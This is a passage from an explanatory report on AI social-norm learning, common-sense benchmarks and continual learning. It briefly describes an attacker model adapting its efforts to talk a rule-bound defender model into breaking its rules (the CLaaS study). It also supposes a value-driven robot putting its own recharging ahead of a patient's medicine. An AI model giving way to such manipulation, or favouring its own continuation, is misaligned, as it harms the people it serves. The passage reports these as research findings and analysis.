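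GPT-4.5 underrated reading in church, giving it 2.73 while people gave it 6.43, probably because people were thinking of hymn books and scripture. It also gave mumbling at the cinema 1.27, against a human average of 4.00. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models rate mumbling low because it generally has a bad reputation, and miss that it is the polite way to talk in a cinema. Claude Sonnet 4 underrated reading in class by 5.74 points.

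Different models also tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging several models' estimates helped very little in the follow-up. Averaging people's estimates helped a lot because each person was wrong in a different way. Combinations of people and models did best.

These results count against the idea that only a creature with a social life can learn social norms. A system trained mostly on text can predict what most people in a country would say about hundreds of ordinary situations. However, the country studied was the United States, which is covered extensively in the models' training text.

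Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, repeated the exercise for 90 societies. More than 25,000 people rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations each. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all made the societies look too similar. For each scenario, the researchers divided the spread of a model's estimates across societies by the spread in the survey, so a ratio of 1 would mean the model had the size of the differences right. The average ratios ranged from 0.43 to 0.49.

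The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. Within a society, their estimates tracked the ratings of the 150 scenarios closely, with average correlations between 0.83 and 0.87. Across societies, the average correlation for a given scenario was only 0.23 to 0.33. So a model may correctly identify that an act is worse in one setting than another in nearly every society, but be much worse at identifying where people mind it most. The comparisons across societies were better for kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, and worst for ordinary activities such as talking or reading a newspaper. None of the four models reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic.

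The models' strong American result did not hold in every society when the researchers compared them with individual respondents. Averaged over societies, the models beat between 46% and 82% of respondents. In each model's worst society the figure was between 2% and 17%, and in its best it was above 90%. The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and about 70% of respondents were students, but GPT-5's accuracy barely improved when the researchers asked it specifically about students' views.

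Norms also change, and most of the models had trouble estimating how. Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, and compared the results with two real surveys. Always guessing "more permissive" would have given the right direction of change for 56% of scenarios. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 46% and 52%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65%.

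Even a perfect national average would be of limited help in a home. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found that norms vary within countries in ways a single national label does not capture. One family may serve elders first while the family next door lets the children start.

### Fitting in with one group

An assistant that joins a family or an office has to work out the norms of those particular people and then act on them. AI systems score much lower on tests of this ability.

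*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares learning a community's norms to a first day of work at a care home, where a new employee has to discover when anyone may change the television channel and how the residents queue for snacks. The test puts a model into a simulated community of six to ten agents, on a simple grid laid out as a café, post office or similar place. The community enforces one hidden norm out of 50, such as a forbidden door, a zigzag queue or a fixed order for taking seats. The norms are deliberately arbitrary so that a model cannot recall them from training. The model can break the norm at any time, but any agent that does gets a red X that everyone can see.

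The model has 200 steps to run its own errands, watch the others and write down the norm it infers. The researchers then freeze that belief and give the model new errands. It succeeds only if it finishes an errand without ever breaking the norm, and the shortest route always breaks it.

Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding on 55.3% of errands, compared with 44.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The errands were easy, since Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals when violations did not count. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its success rate to 90.7%, so it could mostly obey a norm it knew but often failed to discover one. Human players reached 88.0%, but that figure uses the best performance on each norm, so it shows that people can solve the task but is weak evidence of how an ordinary person would do.

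The models learned mainly from their own punishments. Their beliefs improved less when they saw another agent break the norm, and hardly at all when they saw others follow it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep away from members of another group. It then saw 173 moves break this imaginary rule without penalty, but dropped the idea only after one of its own moves was penalized. A household robot that learned this way might have to break a family's norm, for example by spoiling a surprise, before it learned that the norm existed.

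The set-up may explain part of this weakness. Models kept a permanent record of violations but could see only the last ten steps of everything else, so they soon lost evidence of good behaviour. This can't explain all of the weakness, because even ten steps would usually have contained plenty of unpunished moves. Fine-tuning helped only a little. When a small model was trained on some of the norms and tested on others of the same type, its success rate rose from zero to 13.7% at best, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

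The norms of real groups are harder to learn in some ways. Families rarely hold up a red X, their norms change, and members disagree about them. But a newcomer can ask about the norms, which is an important advantage.

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) gave eight language models the transcripts of 38 invented group chats and asked each model to write the next message. In each transcript, the group's members followed an unwritten norm two or three times. One group might answer yes/no questions with only "yes" or "no", and another might respond to bad news with a practical suggestion and no sympathy. On average, the models' replies fitted the norm in 33.2% of chats.

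Some models scored much higher when the instructions mentioned that the conversation might contain a repeated pattern or norm. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.8% to 84.2% and Claude Fable 5 from 47.4% to 81.6%, but GPT-5.5's score barely changed and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse. In separate trials, telling models to find and imitate similar earlier messages could bring scores close to the maximum. The best models could evidently recognise the norm, but they often did not look for it unless prompted.

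The starting scores are low partly because the researchers, who work at a company called Humalike Research, discarded chats in which a Gemini model's ordinary reply already followed the norm. A Gemini model also marked the replies, and its marks matched a human marker's on 85% of a sample of 100. With only 38 chats, small differences between models mean very little.

Success on the test may not always be desirable, because some of its group norms forbid apologising for an obvious mistake or reassuring somebody who has failed. Winiarek and colleagues warn that a model that adapts well may also copy a group's harmful habits. An assistant in a family where everybody mocks the youngest child should notice the habit and decline to join in. To act well in a group, an AI therefore needs to know the group's norms and have some standard for judging them.

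### Machines with needs of their own

Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, defends something close to the strongest version of the premise, holding that a general AI should act on its own values. Zhu's framework has three parts: a cognitive architecture (C), functions that represent skills (U) and functions that represent values (V). Zhu treats every AI system as a point in the space they define. The slogan is "small data for large tasks", in contrast to the usual use of large amounts of data for small tasks.

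Zhu's main example is TongTong, a digital agent in the form of a little girl, which lives and learns continuously in a simulated environment. According to the abstract of Zhu's 2025 ICLR talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, TongTong has desires and goals that generate its plans. In a January 2025 interview, summarised by Yuan (2025) in *Song-Chun Zhu*, Zhu said that a general AI should complete unlimited tasks, make decisions from values, and be good at "seeing what needs to be done".

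The fullest account is in Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, of which Zhu is a co-author. It proposes a test for AGI based on five characteristics:

- **Infinite tasks.** The system can handle tasks that nobody defined in advance.
- **Self-driven task generation.** It finds things to do without detailed instructions, such as comforting a crying baby.
- **Value alignment.** Its values match those of human society and drive what it does.
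- **Causal understanding.** It knows how physical and social causes limit its options. A hungry monkey that cannot jump two metres climbs the tree to reach the bananas.
- **Embodiment.** It acts through a body, which may be physical or virtual.

The test defines a task as a change from one set of world states to another, written T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where each φ contains all the states that meet certain conditions. For example, "Clear the cup from the edge" starts in any state where a cup is at the edge of the table and ends in any state where it is somewhere safe. A computer can generate any number of tasks by sampling different conditions.

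The designers grade five abilities (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning) and values on five levels each. The levels for values rise from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. Each system gets six numbers, one for each ability and one for values. To measure values, the tester gives the agent no instructions. If the agent sees a cup at the edge of a table and moves it unprompted, that counts as evidence that it values safety.

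Only some of this exists. The group has built virtual environments in which agents can practise physical and social tasks, and a set of questions about three-dimensional scenes. The paper describes the full test as a proposal with a prototype platform, and it does not rank AI systems. In a talk, Zhu says that TongTong performs like a child of three or four on the Tong test, but the same group built both the agent and the test. Zhu also argues for the approach partly on grounds of national policy, as a way for China to avoid depending on an American strategy of ever more data and computing power.

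Peng and colleagues' argument for infinite tasks is also flawed. They reason that if some number of tasks is too few to make a system general, adding one more cannot make it general either. The same reasoning would show that no number of grains of sand makes a heap. In practice, they accept that a tester can try only a finite sample of tasks.

The cup example does not settle whether a machine needs values of its own. An assistance-game robot would also move the cup, because it would predict that the resident prefers the cup whole. So would a robot with a rule about fragile objects and edges. Peng and colleagues suggest that designers could assign a high value to human safety. That would build a human need into the machine's goals, which is very different from giving the machine its own need to survive. A robot that needed to keep its battery charged might have to choose between recharging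 and bringing a patient's medicine. Peng and colleagues also call for separate systems to constrain a value-driven AGI, so they evidently do not expect its values to be enough to keep people safe.

The better case for social motives comes from psychology. The editors of *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection of workshop papers on how machines might understand other minds, point out in their note to Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) that trust, reputation, the fear of exclusion and the risk of physical harm shape human social reasoning. They doubt that anyone can separate the reasoning from those pressures, though they allow that a computational stand-in for the pressures might be enough. Yet they end by suggesting that human-like social intelligence should perhaps not be the goal of AI engineering.

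Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) give a simpler account of human norms in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They model people as completing patterns, much as a language model does, by answering the question "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" If that is roughly right, a system could follow norms in much the way people do without feeling shame or fearing exclusion, but it would still need enough experience of the group to learn its patterns.

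The tests of group norms also bear on this disagreement. In NormGym, telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm doubled its success rate, so its main problem was working out what the norm was, rather than not caring about the community. Motives may matter more in the group chats. A nervous new colleague watches how everyone talks, without being told to, because looking foolish is unpleasant. Most of the models did not pay that kind of attention by default. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, though, adding one sentence to the instructions made up for much of the difference, which is far simpler than giving a machine a fear of embarrassment.

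## Do current systems have common sense?

Social norms are only part of common sense. A household robot also needs everyday facts: a glass breaks when it falls on a stone floor, someone carrying a tray can't open the door, and ice melts in a hot pan. People rarely say these things, let alone write them down, and for most of AI's history, researchers assumed machines would need a special way to acquire them.

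### Writing common sense down

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made an early attempt to design a program with common sense in *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper he presented in 1958 and published in 1959. He proposed a program, the "advice taker", that would store facts as sentences in formal logic and derive new sentences from them. His worked example was a trip to the airport. The program starts with the facts that the traveller is at a desk, that the desk and the car are at home, and that home and the airport are in the same county. It also has rules that people can walk around a home and drive around a county. From these it derives a plan to walk to the car and then drive to the airport. By McCarthy's definition, a program has common sense if it can work out for itself enough of the immediate consequences of what it already knows and what it is told.

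The derivation works only if someone has supplied the sentences, and it needs a great many. In *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* (The New Atlantis, 2021), the philosopher William Hasselberger illustrates this with a coffee mug. He knows that the mug will break if it falls from the window but not if it lands on the carpet, that it can hold a handful of batteries, and that it played no part in the French Revolution. Most of these facts had never crossed his mind before he wrote the essay.

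In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project whose staff typed everyday knowledge into a database by hand. Over the following decades they entered tens of millions of statements. *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) retells a story about one of Cyc's failures. Cyc was processing an account of a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor. Its database implied that people have no electrical parts, but it treated Fred and the razor as a single thing with electrical parts, so it asked whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. A rule that the things people hold are not parts of them would solve the problem for razors, phones and hairdryers, but not for pacemakers, which are inside the body.

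### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that looks almost too easy. Its questions, which he called Winograd schemas after an example by Terry Winograd, come in pairs like this one:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

The machine has to say what "it" refers to, and the one word that differs between the sentences reverses the answer. Counting which words tend to occur together helps little, because people describe both trophies and suitcases as big and as small. The program seems to need to know that a thing must be smaller than whatever it goes into. Levesque and his co-designers, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, ruled out pairs that word counts could solve. For example, "The women stopped taking the pills because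 they were pregnant" is a bad question because pills are never pregnant.

Guessing gives a score of 50%, and the best program in a 2016 competition scored only 58%. Language models later did much better using a kind of word statistics. One method replaces "it" with each candidate and has the model calculate which complete sentence is more probable. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a language model called RoBERTa on about 40,000 new questions of the same type, and it then answered 90.1% of the original set correctly, close to the human score.

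*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Davis, Morgenstern and three other researchers, accepts that models had beaten the test but not that they therefore had common sense. A test can turn out to be easier than its designers expected, and the only way to find out is to test the successful models on something else. Doing so is reasonable, though a reader might see it as changing the standard after the fact. The models' success did refute the prediction that a system trained on text would fail at such sentences.

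Some critics were slow to notice that models had improved at interpreting ambiguous sentences. Hasselberger's 2021 essay quotes a sentence from the philosopher John Haugeland, "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", and calls the ambiguity of "it" a real problem for AI. By then, models had been doing well on sentences of this type for two years.

### What a photograph leaves out

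Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Dark, Beyond Deep*, look for common sense in pictures. They compare it to dark matter, which astronomers cannot see but need to explain the movements of what they can see. One of their pictures shows a dog that seems to hang in mid-air. A human viewer knows that a dog needs support, and infers that there must be a glass table under it.

They divide this hidden knowledge into five domains, and the picture can illustrate all of them:

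- **Causality** is about what changes the state of things. Tilting the kettle makes water come out.
- **Physics** is about how objects behave under gravity and other forces. The dog needs something to stand on.
- **Functionality** is about what people can do with a thing. A kettle holds water, and a sheet of glass can serve as a table.
- **Intent** is about what people are trying to do. Somebody turned the ketchup bottle over so that the sauce would run down to the cap.
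- **Utility** is about what people value, which explains why they choose one action over another. The owner of the bottle would presumably rather have ketchup straight away than a tidy table.

Zhu and colleagues also wanted to change how developers train AI. In 2020 a team would typically collect a huge set of labelled pictures and train a network to do one job, such as naming the objects in them. They wanted instead a single system that would acquire common sense and then handle many tasks with little training for each. They called this "small data for big tasks", and Song-Chun Zhu, a co-author, later used much the same slogan for TongTong. Their model for such a system is a person making coffee, who finds the milk, grasps the cup and adds the sugar within a minute, using the same eyes and brain for everything.

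Developers have since followed half of this advice. The leading models of 2026 are single systems that do thousands of tasks, but they were trained on far more data than the systems Zhu and colleagues criticised. The five domains have therefore held up better than the training method, and are still a good list of what to test.

Latapie (2025), in *Common Sense Is All You Need*, goes further and argues that AI can't be autonomous, or work without a person standing by to help, until it has common sense. The main example is the self-driving car. On the industry's scale, a Level 4 car drives itself in certain areas or conditions, sometimes with remote help, while a Level 5 car drives itself anywhere without help. Latapie thinks cars without common sense will get stuck at Level 4, because there will always be another odd gesture or blocked road, and each further improvement will cost more than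 the last.

Latapie's definition of common sense has four parts: learning from context, changing one's reasoning when something unexpected happens, gaining understanding by acting in a real or abstract environment, and starting with minimal prior knowledge. The fourth part is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Latapie offers animals as proof that common sense is achievable, since every animal has enough of it to survive, but also counts innate behaviour as part of what animals have. Innate behaviour, such as a foal standing up within hours of birth, depends on prior knowledge.

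The claim about autonomy also risks being true by definition. If a car reached Level 5 next year, Latapie could say that it must have acquired common sense. The claim therefore needs a separate test of common sense. Latapie suggests the abstract puzzles of the ARC challenge, with the solver allowed only a stated minimum of prior knowledge. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up, on an interactive successor described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. However, its training gave it far more knowledge than Latapie's rule would allow.

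### Scores in late 2026

The best models have caught up with people on written trick questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a test of 213 questions about space, time and social situations, each with six possible answers. In one public example, Beth puts ice cubes, several at a time, into a pan that is frying an egg, and the reader has to say how many whole cubes are in the pan after three minutes. The answer is none because the ice melts, though the question looks like arithmetic.

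SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that nine people averaged 83.7% on its test of everyday reasoning. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, scored 41.7%. By November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro led the SimpleBench table with 76.4%, and in June 2026 the newsletter writer Doroshenko recorded 81.9% for Claude Fable 5. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's copy of the table from 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, both above the human average.

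A three-point lead over people means very little here. Nine people answered 25 questions each, and with only 225 answers, chance alone could easily put the human average five points too high or too low. The models' standard instructions also include a hint to pick "the most realistic answer", which helps because many of the items are trick questions. Even so, the models' scores have more than doubled in two years, and the test no longer shows them behind people.

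Models can also answer an easy question correctly once but fail to do so consistently. On 24 November, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They chose questions that people find easy but that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly in May or June. By November, the top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but scored between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to be right on every repeat of a question and its close variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score.

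A robot that checks every night whether the gas is off and is right 98% of the time will be wrong about seven times a year. However, only 16 of the 544 questions are specifically about common sense and physics, and 73% of the models' wrong answers came from trouble with pictures.

People still have a large lead over AI models in understanding pictures and video. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about things that an image or clip implies but does not show. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by Elorian, the AI company that helped to build the test, gives examples. One question was whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. The same models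 were shown a striped flag blowing towards the camera and answered that the wind was blowing from right to left.

Twenty people answered the questions in their own words, as the models did, and got 93.1% right. GPT-6 Astra got 53.6%, and Gemini 4 Argon has a slightly higher score, 55.4%, on the leaderboard of Scale Labs. The four areas of the test overlap a good deal with the five domains of Zhu and colleagues:

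| Area | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causes, past events and what comes next | 97.0% | 58.2% |
| Space and physics | 94.9% | 53.6% |
| Social understanding | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| Patterns and consequences | 89.2% | 55.6% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% when the researchers removed the pictures, so a model cannot score well by guessing from the wording. Longer reasoning and tools for manipulating the images helped only modestly.

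The human score is somewhat inflated. Reviewers kept 522 of the 3,466 questions that annotators wrote, rejecting those that needed only good eyesight and those whose answers they could not agree on. People naturally do well on questions that other people have already agreed about, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 40 points.

It is less clear whether the gap is a lack of common sense. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from all the models by cause. In 53% of cases, the model misread something visible, such as a size or a direction. In 41%, it failed to infer something hidden, such as a motive or an earlier event. Only 5% came from drawing bad conclusions after getting the facts right. So about half of the failures look more like errors of perception than of common sense. But the two are hard to separate, because people use what they know to interpret what they see.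 Shown a photograph of horses pulling a plough, all three leading models said that the chains hang slack. Someone who knows how heavy a plough is would expect them to be tight.

Acting in a real home is harder still. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts robots' success rate on household tasks at about 12%, although robots can fail these tasks because of poor physical control as well as a lack of common sense.

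### The omelet and the fire

The main philosophical objection to these tests is that they measure the wrong thing. Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, argue that common sense is practical judgment, the ability to tell what matters in a situation and act on it. They imagine a man who keeps making an omelet while the fire alarm sounds and his house burns down. The omelet may be excellent, and he may know how eggs cook and what fires do, but he fails to recognise that the omelet no longer matters.

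They distinguish between completing a task efficiently and engaging in an activity intelligently. The Go program AlphaZero completes its task superbly, but it would keep playing if the building were on fire. A person who plays Go intelligently also knows when to play, when to let a child win, and when to leave. That requires awareness of what else is going on, including commitments that aren't visible at the time, such as a friendship or a job.

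Many everyday goals are also vague at the start. Someone hosting a party has to work out what would make this one good for these guests, and doing so is part of hosting it well, so no one could give a robot a complete definition of success beforehand.

The coffee mug example shows why a bigger store of facts may not help. When a gust of wind comes through Hasselberger's window and ruffles the papers on the desk, the only fact about the mug that matters is that it can serve as a paperweight. Hasselberger doesn't consider the crumbs on the table. A database with a million facts about mugs would still need a way to pick out that one, and adding more facts would make the search longer.

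Hasselberger and Lott conclude from this that developers cannot first build a machine with human-level practical intelligence and then add good values, because judging that a life matters more than an omelet already involves values.

Much of this criticism concerns single-purpose programs and applies less well to the models of 2026. A language model can immediately answer that a fire is more important than breakfast. It is still unclear whether a robot that runs on the model would notice smoke while cooking an omelet if nobody had asked it about fires.

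### Judging by results

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation, because whether it was intelligent was too vague a question to settle directly. Common sense can also be judged by behavior. An onlooker can tell from what the omelet-maker does that he lacks sense, so a robot that turns off the stove, wakes the family and calls the fire brigade has shown good judgment on the same kind of evidence.

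Hasselberger and Lott say that a machine's inner processes need not resemble a person's, as long as it shows the same sort of practical intelligence. They take no position on whether anyone could build such a machine. Hasselberger took a stricter view in an earlier essay in The New Atlantis. He argued that understanding love, guilt or betrayal cannot consist in performing any task correctly, because people know these things from the inside and care about them. By that standard, no test result could be evidence that a machine understands them.

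A single fire drill would be weak evidence, because models learn from text that is full of advice about leaving burning buildings. A better test would check the same knowledge twice, first by asking a question and then by having the event happen, without anyone mentioning it, while the model is doing another job. If common sense is mainly a store of facts, a model that answers correctly should usually act on the event too. If it is a separate skill of judging what matters, a model could answer well but respond badly to the event. The test should also include false alarms, such as a whistling kettle, so that a robot that stops work at every noise fails too.

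*DAYJOB* (2026), a test from Surge AI, which sells training data, gives AI agents 50 realistic tax jobs in which the most important problem is not always the one the client raised. One client, Anna, moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To qualify for a large tax break, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told her that either date would do, but it did not warn her that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past August 2027. The agent evidently knew the two-year rule, because it had just applied it, but it missed the consequence Anna most needed to know.

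The group-chat tests by Winiarek and colleagues provide similar evidence, since some models could follow a norm but rarely looked for one unprompted. Current systems do seem able to know something without noticing when it is relevant, which supports Hasselberger and Lott's account of common sense.

Another kind of test could, like the Winograd schemas, change one detail so that the right action changes too. For example, a robot should put the mug on the papers if the window is open, but take it to the sink if the window is shut. Using new scenes each time would stop a model from relying on examples from its training. A third kind checks whether a system realises that it is missing something and asks. On HiL-Bench, a test of this kind in Scale Labs' collection, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7% and GPT-6 Astra has 65.3%.

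The party is the hardest case to test because it has no agreed right answers. Guo and colleagues kept only questions whose answers everybody agreed on, which is sensible for a benchmark but leaves out the situations where reasonable people differ and judgment matters most. To test those, a tester would have to let the robot help with the party and then ask the guests whether they would want its help again.

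Even then, nobody could distinguish a robot that cares about the guests from one that always acts as if it did. Caring might still make a practical difference if it led a robot to act well in an emergency that no tester had thought of, and testing with a wider range of surprises would eventually reveal that difference.

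## Why is it hard for a trained model to keep learning?

A robot that spoils a party could ask the guests what went wrong and do better next time. But putting that lesson into its weights would require training the network again, which can damage abilities it already has. That risk is a large part of why developers normally freeze a model before release, and it is the main technical support for premise 4, the claim that systems trained once cannot learn on the spot.

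### Two weights, two lessons

The damage can occur even in a network with only two weights. The network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ both start at zero.

In the first lesson, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2, but the network predicts 0. Training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to its input. Both inputs are 1, so the weights rise equally until they reach w = (1, 1), where the prediction is right.

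In the second lesson, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3, but the network predicts 1. Because the second input is 0, changing w₂ wouldn't affect the prediction, so training raises only w₁. The weights end at (3, 1), which gives the right answer for the new input. But for the input from the first lesson, the network now predicts 3 + 1 = 4.

The model could have learned both lessons, because w = (3, −1) gives 2 for the first input and 3 for the second. Training missed that solution because the second lesson measured error only on the new example, so a wrong answer to the old question didn't add to the error.

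Mixing the old example back in solves the problem. Suppose training starts from (3, 1) and alternates:

- On the old example, the network answers 4, so both weights fall by 1, to (2, 0).
- On the new example, it answers 2, so w₁ rises by 1, giving (3, 0).
- On the old example, it answers 3, so both weights fall by 0.5, to (2.5, −0.5).
- On the new example, w₁ rises to 3 again, giving (3, −0.5).

Each round halves the distance between w₂ and −1, so the weights close in on (3, −1). Engineers call this *replay*.

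In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found the same problem in a small network that they taught arithmetic. It learned to add one to single-digit numbers, then lost much of that ability while learning to add two. They called this catastrophic interference, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), Erden objects to the word "forgetting" because it suggests that unused knowledge slowly fades. He prefers "destructive adaptation", since new training overwrites the old knowledge. In one of his examples, a robot cook that moves to a new kitchen has to learn where the utensils are without losing its general cooking skill.

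### Losing the ability to learn

Researchers call a network's ability to retain old knowledge *stability* and its ability to learn new things *plasticity*. Catastrophic forgetting is a failure of stability. A network that trains for long enough can also lose plasticity and learn new things poorly, even if it doesn't need to retain old knowledge.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network gets worse at learning as it trains on more tasks. They paired 1,000 kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, they trained the network on 1,200 images, going through the set 250 times, and then tested it on 200 new images of the same pair. Forgetting earlier pairs couldn't lower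 its score, and later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant that the network had become worse at learning.

Standard networks got up to 88% right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, a much simpler model without hidden layers, and some did worse.

A second experiment added new kinds of object five at a time, while the network continued training on the old ones. Telling more kinds apart is harder, so the researchers compared the network with a fresh one trained from scratch on the same images. At first the experienced network was ahead. After 40 kinds it began to lose ground, and with all 100 kinds its earlier training had left its accuracy 5% lower than the fresh network's.

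Something similar happened to a simulated ant-like robot that was learning to walk. It did well until the researchers changed the friction of the floor, and it adapted worse with each further change.

Many units in these networks had gone dormant, almost never producing any output, and others had become too similar to one another. A network's weights start with a lot of random variety, which long training uses up.

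Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, puts some of it back. Backpropagation is the usual method of working out how to adjust each weight. The new version makes the usual adjustments and then takes three further steps:

1. It scores how much each hidden unit contributes. With *h* for the unit's output and *w* for its outgoing weights, the score *u* becomes 0.99*u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ|*w*|, a running average of recent contributions.
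2. It sets aside units that are too new to judge, for example those with fewer than 1,000 updates behind them.
3. From time to time, it resets the lowest-scoring unit among the rest. The unit gets fresh random incoming weights. Its outgoing weights become zero, so that the reset unit doesn't immediately disturb the network's answers.

In the 100-kinds experiment, the algorithm reset only about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates, and this completely removed the loss of plasticity. A simple penalty on large weights also worked well in many of the tests, so the problem is not built into neural networks.

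It is less clear how much this matters for language models. The networks in these tests were far smaller, and a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. Dohare and colleagues also say that networks may not lose their ability to learn over a small number of tasks, so a robot whose family changes its routine three times a year might never have this problem. Continual backpropagation also does not cure forgetting, which the 100-kinds experiment avoided by having the network keep practising everything it had learned.

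### Practising the old with the new

Replay is the most obvious way to prevent forgetting, and it works, but the pile of old examples keeps growing. If a robot gave equal practice to every day of its life, then after 1,000 days only a thousandth of each session would deal with today. Erden makes this objection, and adds that if the robot practises the old material less, it will forget some of it. Developers train language models in several stages, so they would also have to replay something from each.

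Stored experience can also help a system learn more from what has just happened. Some popular reinforcement-learning methods need several attempts at the same situation, but a household robot gets only one attempt at each wet morning. It can't go back and bring the umbrella to see whether the resident would have preferred that. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"), a system that learns from one attempt at each situation. It stores each attempt with its score, and a second process repeatedly draws on this store to train the model while it is in use. The training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adjusts a small set of added ones.

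In one test, a defender model had to obey complicated rules while an attacker model tried to talk it into breaking them and changed its attacks as the defender improved. The defender resisted 27.2% of attacks before training. After 100 scenarios, the best of three training methods raised this rate to 75.2%.

With one of the other methods, results improved as the researchers reused old attempts for longer, up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50 because the stored attempts then came from a version of the model that behaved too differently from the current one. The system also needs an automatic checker to score every attempt, which is easy to provide for written rules but much harder for umbrellas.

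### Protecting the weights that matter

Another approach keeps no old examples and makes the important weights harder to change. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), at DeepMind, introduced the best-known version, *elastic weight consolidation*, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. When a network moves from task A to task B, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

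Here L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ estimates how quickly errors on task A would grow if weight *i* moved, and comes from a table called the Fisher information matrix. The effect is like tying each weight to its old value with a spring that is stiffer the more task A depends on that weight.

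The two-weight network shows a limit of the method. After the first lesson both weights matter equally, so F₁ = F₂ = 1. If λ is 1 and L_B is half the squared error, the formula is smallest at w = (2, 1). The network then answers 3 to the old question instead of 2, and 2 to the new one instead of 3. It never reaches (3, −1), because the formula treats each weight separately and doesn't account for the fact that w₁ can safely rise if w₂ falls by the same amount. The method does better in large networks, where a new task can often use weights that matter little to the old one.

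Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it on ten Atari video games. A program that matched people at all ten would get a total score of 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, because the program lost its skill at each game when it trained on the next. With the springs, it learned to play several games, though it also had other help, including a few weights reserved for each game and a separate store of recent play.

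Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on handwritten digits in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting, and found that it makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient, as one would expect from a method that resists changes to the weights that matter for earlier tasks.

A more recent method changes very few weights in the first place. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They replaced one layer of a language model with a table of a million memory slots, each holding trainable weights. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model consults only a tiny fraction of the slots. When a new fact arrives, the method does the following:

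1. It counts how often text about the fact uses each slot.
2. It multiplies each slot's share of the total by log(1,001 / (*n* + 1)), where *n* is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text also use that slot.
3. It trains the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else.

A slot that all 1,000 batches use scores zero, since log(1,001 / 1,001) = 0. This protects slots that help with grammar or other general matters. One of the facts was that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* was named Vienna, and changing 25 of the million slots was enough for the model to answer a question about it.

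The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, then tested it on unrelated general questions. Its score fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights of a comparable model, and by 71% when they used LoRA.

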